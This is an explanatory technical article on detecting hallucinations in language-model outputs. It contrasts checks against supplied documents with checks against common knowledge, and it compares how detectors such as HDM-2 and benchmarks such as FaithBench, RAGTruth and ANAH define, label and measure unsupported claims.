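# Detecting hallucinations in language model outputs by claim type: claims about the supplied context and claims of common knowledge

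## What is a hallucination, and why does the right check depend on the claim?

A large language model (LLM) writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The text reads fluently whether or not it is right. Some of its statements have no evidence behind them, and researchers call these hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a second program that checks the model's output and marks these statements, ideally before anyone acts on them.

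A detector has to check each statement against something, and one short answer can contain statements that need different checks. Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on an LLM and gives it a kettle's product page, which allows returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer asks about returns and about taking the kettle on a mountain holiday. The assistant writes: "Happy to help! You can return the kettle within 30 days of delivery. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. On a high mountain it boils at a higher temperature."

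The return period comes from the page. The boiling point at sea level isn't on the page, but it is in any physics textbook. The sentence about mountains is false, because water boils at a lower temperature where the air is thinner. "Happy to help!" contains no claim to check.

If we check all four sentences only against the product page, the return period passes and the other three fail, including a true sentence about water and a harmless courtesy. If we check them only against general knowledge, we judge both sentences about water correctly, but we can't verify the return period. Some shops offer 14 days and others offer 30 or 60, so general knowledge would have given us no reason to object if the assistant had written 60.

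*HALLUCINOT* (Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2025), which describes the AIMon Labs detector HDM-2, gives a shorter example of the same point. The detector receives a paragraph that lists the members of the band Metallica but does not mention where the band comes from. One answer places the band's origin in the USA, another in Canada. The paragraph supports neither answer, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge. Both answers also call Lars Ulrich a guitarist, which the paragraph contradicts by listing him as the drummer.

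### Faithfulness and factuality

The context is everything the model receives for a particular answer: documents, the results of any tools it has used, and the text of the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the context, and the model answers from them. RAG is meant to reduce hallucination, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) notes that models given the right documents still often add unsupported material or contradict those documents.

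A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that the relevant evidence contradicts or does not support. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which evidence is relevant. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, treats a statement as supported, contradicted or undetermined only relative to a body of evidence *E*. For faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied context, *E* is the provided source or the retrieved material. For factuality, which is agreement with the world, *E* is a reference for world knowledge, written *W*ₜ. The *t* stands for time, because a sentence about the current prime minister can be true one year and false the next.

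The two properties vary independently, so there are four cases. To illustrate all four, suppose the kettle's product page also says the stainless-steel body contains no iron, although stainless steel is mostly iron.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The context supports it** | "You can return the kettle within 30 days." | "The steel body contains no iron." (The page has this wrong and the assistant repeats it.) |
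| **The context does not support it** | "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." | "On a high mountain water boils at a higher temperature." |

Detectors differ in how they classify claims that have only one of the two properties. The sentence about iron is accurate for someone who wanted a summary of the page, but wrong for a customer with a question about metals. Paudel and colleagues treat the context, where there is one, as the primary reference. They argue that users supply documents because these are more recent or more specific than what the model learned in training. That reasoning works well for return periods but poorly for the composition of steel.

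They make an exception to the context's authority for the sentence about sea level. Their scheme sorts statements into four classes before judging them, so that a true statement of common knowledge or a polite remark does not count as a hallucination merely because the documents omit it. This is partly for a practical reason, since staff who see too many false alarms stop reading them. But a compliance department may want every sentence traceable to an approved document, and would then treat even a true sentence as a defect if it could not be traced. The right policy depends on what the answer is for, which a detector cannot determine from the sentence.

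Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela et al., 2025) counts any statement that conflicts with established world knowledge or the provided context, including mistakes the model learned from wrong training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) separates hallucination from factuality and defines hallucination as a departure from the user's input or the training data. A falsehood that a model faithfully reproduces from its training data is therefore a hallucination under the *HALoGEN* definition but not under the *HalluLens* definition, taken literally. Anyone comparing two published hallucination rates needs to check which definition was used for each.

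### From a sentence to a score

Understanding how detectors work requires only a little background on LLMs. An LLM splits text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, mixing in information from the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. The model uses the hidden state from the last layer to compute the probability of each possible next token.

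A detector usually contains a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to turn an input into a score, typically between 0 and 1. Some classifiers take in text, such as a document and a sentence to check against it. Others take in hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a model whose weights stay fixed.

Turning the score into a verdict requires a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a sentence that scores 0.7 gets a flag and one that scores 0.4 does not. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms. A high score from HDM-2 means "probably hallucinated", but some detectors use the opposite scale. The classifier from the search company Vectara, for example, gives high scores to faithful text and treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination.

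### Measuring a detector

Suppose people have labelled 200 sentences and found 100 hallucinated and 100 sound. A detector then reads the same sentences, with these results:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated (100)** | 80 | 20 |
| **Sound (100)** | 10 | 90 |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix, and most of the figures in the literature come out of one.

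- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 of 90, or 0.89.
- Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches: 80 of 100, or 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80), which is 0.84. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot make up for dreadful precision with perfect recall.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one on hallucinated sentences (0.80) and one on sound sentences (0.90). Here it is 0.85.

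AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed from the detector's scores because it summarizes performance at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, if high scores mean hallucinated. If two hallucinated sentences score 0.9 and 0.3 and two sound ones score 0.4 and 0.1, the hallucinated sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5. The confusion matrix above gives a single point on the curve, where the detector catches 80% of hallucinations and falsely flags 10% of sound sentences. A detector that outputs only yes or no has only one such point, and its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy.

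F1 depends on how common hallucinations are in the test set, which is a major weakness for measuring hallucination detection. The same detector, catching 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flagging 10% of sound sentences, gets a different F1 score if only the mix of the 200 sentences changes.

| Share hallucinated | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
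| 80% | 128 of 160 | 4 of 40 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 16 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The detector is the same in every row. As the share of sound sentences grows, the same 10% false-alarm rate produces more false alarms and there are fewer hallucinations to catch, so precision falls and F1 falls with it. If *r* is recall, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the hallucinated share of the test set, F1 equals 2*rp* / ((1 + *r*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)), which depends on *p*. Balanced accuracy, (*r* + 1 − *f*) / 2, does not, and neither does AUROC, because it compares one hallucinated sentence with one sound sentence at a time.

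F1 can also make a useless detector look better than it is. On a test set where half the sentences are hallucinated, a program that flags every sentence has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, but its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as a coin toss. Paudel and colleagues got a similar result when they asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, the small general-purpose model on which they built HDM-2, to judge answers from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about popular misconceptions. Without further training, the model had an F1 of 61.6% but a balanced accuracy of only 48.6%.

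### How often models do this with the documents in front of them

The problem arises in customer-support assistants whenever a company's policies differ from the usual ones. It also arises in summarising tools, in search assistants that answer from retrieved pages, and in the work of legal and compliance teams. Belikova and Rykov point out that in agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks in many steps, an unfaithful statement from an early step can enter the system's memory or go on to another tool, and later steps then build on it.

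The most detailed recent figures come from law. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined answers to 149 questions on the GDPR, the European data-protection regulation, and 168 on a French-language national civil code. They split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that can be verified separately, and looked for claims that the evidence contradicted or did not support. Their best system paired GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, with a keyword-based retriever. On the GDPR questions, 1.5% of its claims were contradicted or unsupported, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. On the civil code questions, the figures were 1.2% and 8.3%.

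Both GDPR numbers are correct, and they differ mostly because the answers are long, averaging about 18 claims each. If every claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being bad, about 24% of answers would contain a bad one, which is close to what Das and colleagues found. The retriever also matters, since the same GPT-5 with a different one produced a bad claim in 36.2% of its GDPR answers. The weakest system, built on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 48.3%. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims, but it is hard to use. For GPT-5 with the keyword retriever on the civil code, it is 16.6% of answers, twice the broader rate, which should be at least as high.

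Other tests measure other failures. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of invented facts, then asked 35 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) about people, things and details absent from those documents. Any specific answer to a question about a non-existent entity is a fabrication, so the scoring needs no human or AI judge. With 32,000 tokens of context, the best model fabricated answers 1.19% of the time and other leading models 5 to 7%. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested fabricated answers more than 10% of the time. These rates apply to questions the documents can't answer, so a shop whose customers mostly ask about things the product page covers should see fewer fabrications.

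Models appear to do worse on summaries. In November 2025 Vectara had models summarise more than 7,700 articles and reported hallucinations in 13.6% of summaries from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and in over 10% from GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lowest rate was 3.3%, from the small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But the prompt forbids the model to use its own knowledge, so an added fact breaks the rules even if it is true, and some of the flagged summaries may contain nothing false. Vectara also labels the summaries with its own classifier, whose mistakes affect the rates. Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports accuracy scores of 69.6% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro on answers grounded in supplied documents, though an answer can fail for reasons other than an unsupported statement.

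When few claims are bad, even a detector with good balanced accuracy can raise mostly false alarms. The detector from the confusion matrix has a balanced accuracy of 0.85. On 10,000 claims of which 1.5% are bad, as in GPT-5's GDPR answers, it would catch 120 of the 150 bad claims and wrongly flag 985 good ones. Its precision would be 0.11 and its F1 0.19, so a reviewer who checked every flag would find nothing wrong about nine times out of ten.

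## Which kinds of claim are distinguished, and where are the borders?

Paudel and colleagues designed HDM-2 for companies, and their four classes differ in where a company would look a statement up.

- Context-based claims: the documents supplied with the question.
- Common-knowledge claims: public reference works such as Wikipedia.
- Enterprise-specific claims: an organisation's own records. These claims concern private facts, such as an internal product catalogue or unpublished research, that the supplied documents leave out.
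- Innocuous statements: nowhere. "I'm an AI assistant" keeps the conversation polite and needs no check.

The two answers about Metallica illustrate the first two classes. HDM-2 labelled their sentences as follows.

| Sentence in the answer | What the paragraph contains | HDM-2's label |
|---|---|---|
| "Metallica is a musical band that originates from USA." | Nothing about origin | Common knowledge |
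| "Metallica is a musical band that originates from Canada." | Nothing about origin | Common-knowledge hallucination |
| "Lars Ulrich is a guitarist." | Ulrich is the drummer | Hallucination |
| "James Hetfield is a singer." | The same | Context knowledge |

The classes overlap. Wikipedia also lists Ulrich as a drummer, so the third sentence would be a false common-knowledge claim if nobody had supplied the paragraph. It is context-based here only because Paudel and colleagues give the context priority. A claim's class therefore depends on the documents as well as on the sentence, and a detector can't assign it from the wording alone. (Strictly, the paragraph doesn't rule out that Ulrich also plays guitar. The label depends on reading the list of instruments as complete.)

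Private facts also change category depending on the context. If the assistant mentions the kettle shop's 20% staff discount, the claim is context-based when the staff handbook is in the context. Without the handbook it is enterprise-specific, and nobody outside the shop could tell the real discount from an invented one. Paudel and colleagues suggest training the underlying model further on a company's own texts and adding a classifier for such claims, but they report results only for the context and common-knowledge checks. According to AIMon's *Hallucination*, the documentation page for HDM-2, the standard version does not flag enterprise-specific statements unless the context covers them. This avoids flagging true company facts by mistake, but it may also miss invented policies.

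The documentation also omits the class of innocuous statements and adds one called "fabrication", with the example "Cristiano Ronaldo is a cricket player." Its example of a common-knowledge error is "Venus is the closest planet to the Sun." A reader could refute both with an encyclopaedia, so the difference between the two classes is unclear.

### What counts as common knowledge

Paudel and colleagues define common knowledge as "widely accepted facts that are verifiable by established sources" and that a model probably stored in its weights during training. Their definition covers facts about the world and common sense about what words mean and how people and objects behave.

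Taken literally, this definition covers only true statements, so it would exclude the false claim "Metallica comes from Canada". It works better if we apply it to the question a claim answers. Established sources record where Metallica comes from, and a model has probably learned it, so any claim about the band's origin, true or false, is a common-knowledge claim.

That leaves two conditions, and a claim can meet one without the other. Anyone can look up the population of a small village in a census, but a model with three billion parameters has probably not learned it. A rumour about an unreleased phone may appear often in a model's training data, although no established source confirms or denies it. The first condition establishes the right answer, and the second determines whether a detector like HDM-2 could have learned it, since HDM-2 does not search for evidence and relies on what Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct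 has learned.

The definition is also vague about which model's weights count. A large model may write a true sentence about something the detector's small model never learned. Paudel and colleagues assume that LLMs trained on similar text have similar factual knowledge, an assumption that is more plausible for the location of the Louvre than for the village.

The HDM-2 paper gives false and little-known claims the same label when it compares HDM-2 with general-purpose models. Its prompt tells those models to judge whether a sentence is a well-known fact, and to answer "Incorrect" if it contains "incorrect, obscure, disputed, or unlikely-to-be-known information". A model that followed this instruction would reject a true but obscure claim, such as a village's correct population.

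When a fact changes, a claim can also meet one of the two conditions but not the other. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. When asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo, although Paris had hosted the 2024 Games by the time they wrote. They call this a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. Under the definition of Paudel and colleagues, established sources name Paris while the model's weights still encode Tokyo. A detector built on a model with the same training cutoff could pass the outdated answer and flag the correct one.

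The "widely accepted" criterion fails for popular misconceptions. Many people believe that bats are blind, and a model will have seen the claim often, but it is false according to reference works. Requiring an established source correctly excludes the claim, provided that the model learned the correction as well as the myth.

Some schemes treat disputed claims in opposite ways. Bang and colleagues do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if something in the training data supports it. Paudel and colleagues' comparison prompt puts disputed claims under "Incorrect". If historians disagree about the size of an ancient army, a sentence giving an estimate found in the training data would not be a hallucination under the first rule but would be "Incorrect" under the second.

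Knowledge can also be common in one group and rare in another. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators marked hallucinations in LLM-written summaries of short passages. One of their labels, "benign", is for clear hallucinations that are supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so that a reader finds them acceptable or welcome. In one example, the passage mentions "President Biden" and the summary has "Joe Biden". This is labelled benign, with a note acknowledging that the label involves "chauvinistically" assuming that a sitting US president's first name is familiar almost everywhere. That assumption applied to Biden only until he left office in January 2025.

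Two longer examples show how small the difference between benign and unwanted additions can be. One passage describes *Finding Dory* without calling it a film, and the summary adds that it is one. The label is "benign", because a reader could infer the fact or check it against general knowledge. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and more than two dozen other countries as of 22 February 2020, and the summary calls them cases of "the disease". The label is "unwanted", on the grounds that the passage never specifies a disease, although most adults who remember 2020 would easily supply the word.

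Many passages in the pilot run were hard to annotate because they used European sports terms that the annotators did not know. Bao and colleagues removed the problem samples, so the final benchmark probably contains few cases that test whether a sports fan's knowledge counts as common.

The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance), was 0.748 on the clear classes, consistent and unwanted. Grouping benign with consistent lowered it to 0.679, and adding a third class for "questionable" cases lowered it to 0.58. These figures come after a second round in which annotators discussed their differences; in the first round alpha could be as low as 0. AIMon likewise warns that common-knowledge labels may be subjective when a fact depends on interpretation or phrasing. Such disagreement affects any detector trained or scored on these labels.

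### Inferences and mixed sentences

Some claims can be verified only by combining the context with general knowledge. Suppose the product page gives the kettle's voltage as 230 volts, and the assistant writes, "It won't heat properly from an ordinary socket in the United States." The claim follows from the page plus the fact that ordinary American sockets supply about 120 volts. A detector that checks the claim separately against the page and against general knowledge could reject it both times, because neither check has both premises.

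Annotators label inferences differently. Bao and colleagues label one summary as benign although it calls the University of Mississippi's student body diverse and the passage gives only figures (23% minority students, and international students from 90 nations). Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) are stricter in *RAGTruth*, a large collection of labelled RAG answers. In one example, the instruction in the source recipe is to stir in onions, and the model writes "cooked onions". They label the added word as a subtle introduction of baseless information, a category that includes inferred details and "commonly observed norms".

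Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CogniBench*, handle inferences separately. Their "factual" statements restate the context, while their "cognitive" statements infer, explain or evaluate. An annotator puts up to three questions to each cognitive statement, borrowed from the way courts weigh circumstantial evidence:

1. Is it rational, meaning reasonable to believe even without direct evidence? If not, it is misleading.
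2. Is it grounded, meaning that it follows logically from the available information? If not, it is speculative.
3. Is it unequivocal, with no other reasonable interpretation? If not, it is reliable. If so, it is unequivocal.

Misleading and speculative statements count as hallucinations. The required level depends on the use. Rational may be enough for a fictional character, but Tang and colleagues want an AI doctor to be unequivocal. Annotators who worked through the questions in order agreed on 96.2% of labels, compared with 91.5% for those who picked a category directly.

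In dialogues that GPT-4 helped to generate, 13.9% of factual statements had no support in the context, and the hallucination rate for cognitive statements was 4.6 times as high. Part of that gap arises because Tang and colleagues count speculation as hallucination. Their questions don't fully settle the kettle case, because the voltage claim is grounded only if the American mains supply counts as "available information", and for factual statements they accept nothing from outside the context.

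A sentence can also contain two claims of different kinds. In "Metallica is a musical band that originates from USA", "band" comes from the paragraph and "USA" from elsewhere. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a worse case, in which a model's summary of a news story mentioned "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and the "2016 London mayoral election". The year was correct, though the article didn't give it. The name was wrong, since the article was about Zac Goldsmith and there was no MP called Zac Goldwin. A single label for the whole sentence can't reflect both the true addition and the false one. HDM-2 scores individual tokens in its context check, but its common-knowledge check gives one score per sentence, so two outside facts in the same sentence get the same score.

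### True statements that the documents do not support

Researchers were debating true but unsupported content before chatbots became common. Maynez and colleagues studied systems that summarize a BBC news article in one sentence. For each of 500 articles, three annotators read four machine-written summaries and one by a journalist, and marked whatever the article did not support. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept unsupported content if it was true and improved the summary, partly because journalists add background too. But over 90% of the added material was wrong, so little of it would have been acceptable under this exception.

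Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a very different balance between factual and non-factual hallucinations. They labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries that BART, a newer model, generated from BBC articles. Of these entities, 441 were absent from the article but factual, and 421 were absent and not factual. In one case the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

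By this count, about half of the added entities were true. The newer model may explain some of the difference from the earlier result. The unit of judgement probably matters too, because Maynez and colleagues judged each summary as a whole, so one false detail could make a summary count as false even if its other details were true. Cao and colleagues also labelled an entity non-factual if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it, so correct statements about a company's private affairs would count as false.

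They then built a detector that handles support and truth separately. For each entity *e*, one language model estimates a prior probability *P*(*e* | *c*) from the rest of the summary, *c*. A second model estimates a posterior probability *P*(*e* | *c*, *S*) from both *c* and the source article, *S*. They reasoned that the article should do little to raise the probability of a false detail. A simple classifier uses the two probabilities, and whether the entity appears in the article, to predict whether the entity is hallucinated and whether it is factual.

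The classifier judged whether information was in the article with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a baseline that used only word overlap. It judged whether the information was true with 91.0% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for the baseline, because this task benefited from what language models had learned elsewhere. The test covered only entities in summaries by a single model, but it is early evidence that the two kinds of claim need different checks.

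Later benchmarks differ widely in how far they keep the distinction between support and truth. Bao and colleagues keep most of it. When they score detectors, they count benign additions as sound, and unwanted and questionable ones as hallucinated. Which classes count as hallucinated affects how the summarising models compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49.2% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of ten models. When questionable and benign cases were included, its rate rose to 83.6% and it tied for seventh. These rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the benign class more narrowly, as information that world knowledge supports but the article lacks, and does not mention the reader's approval.

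Niu and colleagues count true but unsupported statements as hallucinations, because models often get details wrong when they write from memory and their knowledge may be out of date. They label spans that may be true as *implicit_true*, so that others can choose not to count them. This choice affects 1,928 of the 14,289 hallucinated spans (13.5%), and 29% of those in question answering.

The flag isn't a label for common knowledge, though. One of their examples is the name of a local officer, which may be correct but which few people know. Reusing the flagged spans as examples of common knowledge would therefore include facts that a probe is unlikely to confirm.

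*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compares each sentence of an answer with a reference text from an encyclopaedia, using four labels: no hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable and no fact. A true statement missing from the reference is labelled unverifiable, which the paper treats as a type of hallucination. The labelling prompt in *ANAH-v2* (2024) keeps that rule. Because the reference covers only one topic, a sentence can be labelled unverifiable even if another article in the same encyclopaedia confirms it.

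The "no fact" label, which covers sentences such as "I hope my reply is helpful", serves the same purpose as the innocuous class. It applies to only about 2% of sentences. GPT-4, which produced the first draft of the labels, matched the human annotators on only 28.7% of "no fact" cases, compared with 90.2% of sentences without hallucinations. It tended to apply the label to sentences that were just vague or that summed up the answer. A detector that made the same mistake would leave real claims unchecked.

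Tang and colleagues label any factual statement without support in the context as "invented". Their automatic labeller, also GPT-4, sometimes accepted true facts that the context did not mention. They treated this as an error and added examples to the prompt to correct it. vLLM Semantic Router's *TruthLens* (2025), a design for checking answers as they pass between a model and its users, instead limits its definition to unverifiable claims that are not common knowledge, but it does not define common knowledge.

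The table applies each rule to two sentences from the kettle assistant. The product page mentions neither.

| Scheme | "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." | "Happy to help!" |
|---|---|---|
| Paudel and colleagues | Common knowledge, no hallucination | Innocuous |
| Bao and colleagues | Benign hallucination, scored as sound | No separate label |
| Niu and colleagues | Baseless information, flagged *implicit_true* | No separate label |
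| Ji and colleagues | Unverifiable hallucination | No fact |
| Tang and colleagues | Invented | No separate label |
| vLLM Semantic Router | Exempt as common knowledge | No separate label |

A detector trained on the labels of Niu and colleagues learns to flag the sentence about water. That is acceptable for a context check if a later step decides whether the sentence is true, but without that step the customer gets a warning about a basic fact of physics.

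Belikova and Rykov match the labels of many benchmarks and warn that the correspondences are "many-to-many rather than exact equivalences". For example, they group the baseless information of Niu and colleagues with the "unwanted extrinsic" class of Bao and colleagues because both consist of unsupported additions. But baseless information includes true additions and the "unwanted extrinsic" class excludes them, so a detector's judgment of the same sentence could be right under one scheme and wrong under the other.

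### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Researchers also use the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in incompatible senses. Maynez and colleagues used them to describe where the material in a summary came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. Neither label depends on whether the material is true, so the correct "2016" in the Goldwin summary is extrinsic. *FaithBench* uses "extrinsic" only for additions that are not factual.

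Bang and colleagues redefined extrinsic hallucinations as content inconsistent with the model's training data, while intrinsic ones are still inconsistent with the input. They present this as a return to the categories in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), adapted to LLMs. The boundary is loose because their account of intrinsic hallucination also mentions content that the input merely fails to support, so "Metallica comes from Canada" could be both intrinsic and extrinsic.

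The open-source project vLLM (2025) reverses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in its description of HaluGate, a detector for answers that rely on tools. In its main example, a tool reports that builders worked on the Eiffel Tower from 1887 to 1889 and that it is 330 metres tall, but the model answers 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate's developers call this error extrinsic, and they use "intrinsic" for a false claim with nothing to check it against, such as a wrong birth year for Einstein from a model that has called no tool. *TruthLens*, from the same project and month (December 2025), uses the terms the other way round.

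| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misrepresents material in the document | Adds material from outside the document, true or false |
| Bao and colleagues | Contradicts the passage | Has no support in the passage and is not factual |
| Bang and colleagues | Inconsistent with the input | Inconsistent with the training data |
| vLLM, HaluGate | False, with no context to check it against | Conflicts with the supplied context or lacks support there |
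| vLLM Semantic Router, *TruthLens* | Contradicts the context | Not verifiable from the context and not common knowledge |

"Lars Ulrich is a guitarist" is therefore intrinsic in every row except HaluGate's, where it is extrinsic. This matters when choosing a detector, because HaluGate's developers state that it can't detect intrinsic hallucinations, by which they mean that it can't check a fact such as Einstein's birth year without a source. If a factual question comes with no tool result, HaluGate only marks the answer as unverified. A reader who knew the terms from Maynez and colleagues would wrongly conclude that HaluGate misses contradictions of the supplied documents, which are the errors it was built to catch.

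## How does a detector decide which kind of claim a sentence makes?

A detector can't determine a claim's class from the wording alone, so it must either use a procedure to find the class or work without it. Developers have settled on four designs, which differ in what the detector decides first.

| Design | Steps | What happens to "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" |
|---|---|---|
| Sort first | Label every sentence by type, then send each type to its own check | The sorter labels it common knowledge, and only the common-knowledge check runs |
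| Context first | Compare every sentence with the documents, then test what fails against general knowledge | It fails against the product page and goes on to the common-knowledge check |
| Joint labelling | Ask a language model for type and verdict in one step | The model returns a single label, which depends on the labels in the prompt |
| Prompt gate | Decide from the user's request whether to check the answer at all | The customer asked a factual question, so the detector checks the whole answer |

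### Sorting before checking

In the kettle answer, a sorter would label the claim about the return period context-based, the two sentences about water common knowledge, and "Happy to help!" innocuous. Each check would then receive only the sentences it is designed to test, and neither would receive the greeting.

When a detector sorts claims before checking them, no later step corrects a sorting mistake. If the sorter labels "You can return the kettle within 60 days" as common knowledge, the detector never compares it with the product page. The sentence alone also doesn't show whether the page covers the claim, so the sorter has to process the documents too, which duplicates much of the context check.

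In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for reports written by AI research agents, a language model extracts the claims in a report and assigns each to one of six types. Two of the types are for claims that rely on a citation given earlier, in the same section or a previous one, so the verifier has to look back for the evidence. The later steps, however, depend mainly on whether a claim needs external evidence at all.

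*RAVE* (2025) adds a web search before GPT-4o decides whether a claim is verifiable. The model receives each relevant snippet with its web domain, a relevance score and a credibility score for the source. It uses these to judge whether good evidence exists, not whether the claim is true. This test is close to the "established sources" half of the definition of common knowledge. It should separate the boiling point of water, which many reliable pages cover, from the kettle shop's staff discount, which none do. However, it can't distinguish the real discount from an invented one, and every claim requires a search.

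### Checking the context first

HDM-2 has no sorter. Its context check reads the whole response, and the sentences that fail go to the common-knowledge check whatever their type.

Paudel and colleagues specify three inputs: the context *c* (the documents and the prompt), the response *r*, and a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. Because the prompt is part of the context, a sentence that repeats a customer's mistaken premise could pass as supported.

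The context check, whose workings the next section covers, produces one score for the whole response and one for each token. To get from tokens to sentences, HDM-2 applies a function *f* to the token scores *h*₁, …, *h*ₘ of each sentence. If the result is greater than *t*, the sentence becomes a candidate and goes on to the common-knowledge check. Paudel and colleagues offer three choices of *f*:

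- the maximum, the highest token score in the sentence;
- the mean, the sum of the scores divided by *m*;
- the share of tokens that score above a cut-off *γ*.

Suppose the kettle assistant writes "Return within 60 days", although the page allows 30. Suppose also that each word is one token, the tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and *t* and *γ* are both 0.5.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Candidate? |
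|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Highest of the four | 0.9 | Yes |
| Mean | (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 | 0.325 | No |
| Share above *γ* | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | No |

Only the maximum catches the wrong number. Lowering *t* to 0.3 would let the mean catch it too, but not the share, so a threshold tuned for one rule doesn't work for another. The gap between the mean and the maximum grows in longer sentences. If the wrong number is one of 20 tokens and the other 19 score 0.1, the mean is only 0.14, while the maximum is still 0.9.

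The maximum has the opposite problem, because a mistakenly high score on one token makes a sound sentence a candidate. If each token in a sound sentence had an independent 2% chance of scoring above 0.5 by mistake, about a third of sound 20-token sentences would become candidates.

Missing a bad sentence is worse than making a sound one a candidate by mistake, because the missed sentence gets no further test while the sound one is checked again. This favours using the maximum, up to a point. If noise makes "Return within 30 days" a candidate, the common-knowledge check can't confirm it, because the sentence states one shop's policy.

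AIMon's *Model Card for Hallucination Detection Model (HDM-2-3B)*, which accompanies the downloadable version, has an example that shows the whole route. The context gives a hospital's enrolment figures for four clinical trials, and the response mixes several kinds of claim:

- "Heart disease remains the leading cause of death globally" isn't in the context, but the common-knowledge check clears it.
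- A sentence claiming 500 patients in the hospital's largest trial contradicts the context, where the largest has 220. It scores 1.00.
- A sentence claiming that the hospital has led regional enrolments since 2020 isn't in the context either, and AIMon's own comment calls it enterprise knowledge. It scores 0.918.

HDM-2 does not output a claim's type, so the user has to infer it from the other outputs. AIMon's *Hallucination Detection Model (HDM-2)*, the page for the software package, lists these as severity scores, high-scoring words, candidate sentences and a common-knowledge result for each candidate, and presents them as a help in sorting a response into the four classes. A candidate that the common-knowledge check clears is probably common knowledge. A sentence that never became a candidate could be context-based or innocuous. A sentence that fails both checks could contradict the documents,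 be false in general, or be true but concern a private matter.

### Conflicting accounts of HDM-2

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested HDM-2 alongside six other detectors in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*. In their account, HDM-2 first uses a "lightweight classifier" to put each sentence into one of the four classes, then sends context-based claims through a "retrieval-augmented consistency check" and common-knowledge claims to a probe.

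Only the part about the probe matches the original paper. Paudel and colleagues describe a context module, a common-knowledge module and optional extras, but no four-way sentence classifier. Their training labels wouldn't support one, since they have only three classes: supported by the context, supported by general knowledge, and hallucinated. HDM-2 doesn't retrieve anything either. It takes documents as input, which a company's own RAG system may supply.

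The mistake may have come from the paper's opening, where the four classes are introduced with a promise of detection techniques for each. It may not have affected the test, in which Lu and colleagues used HDM-2's score for the whole text. But anyone who relies on their description to build or choose a detector would expect a type label that HDM-2 doesn't produce.

AIMon's documents are inconsistent about how HDM-2 handles innocuous statements. In the paper's comparison of detection methods, HDM-2 has ticks for innocuous and enterprise-specific statements, although the paper reports results for neither. According to the model card, greetings such as "Can I help you with something else?" are not marked as hallucinations. But Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues write in *HDM-2*, the announcement of 17 April 2025, that identifying innocuous statements is a feature of the paid enterprise version.

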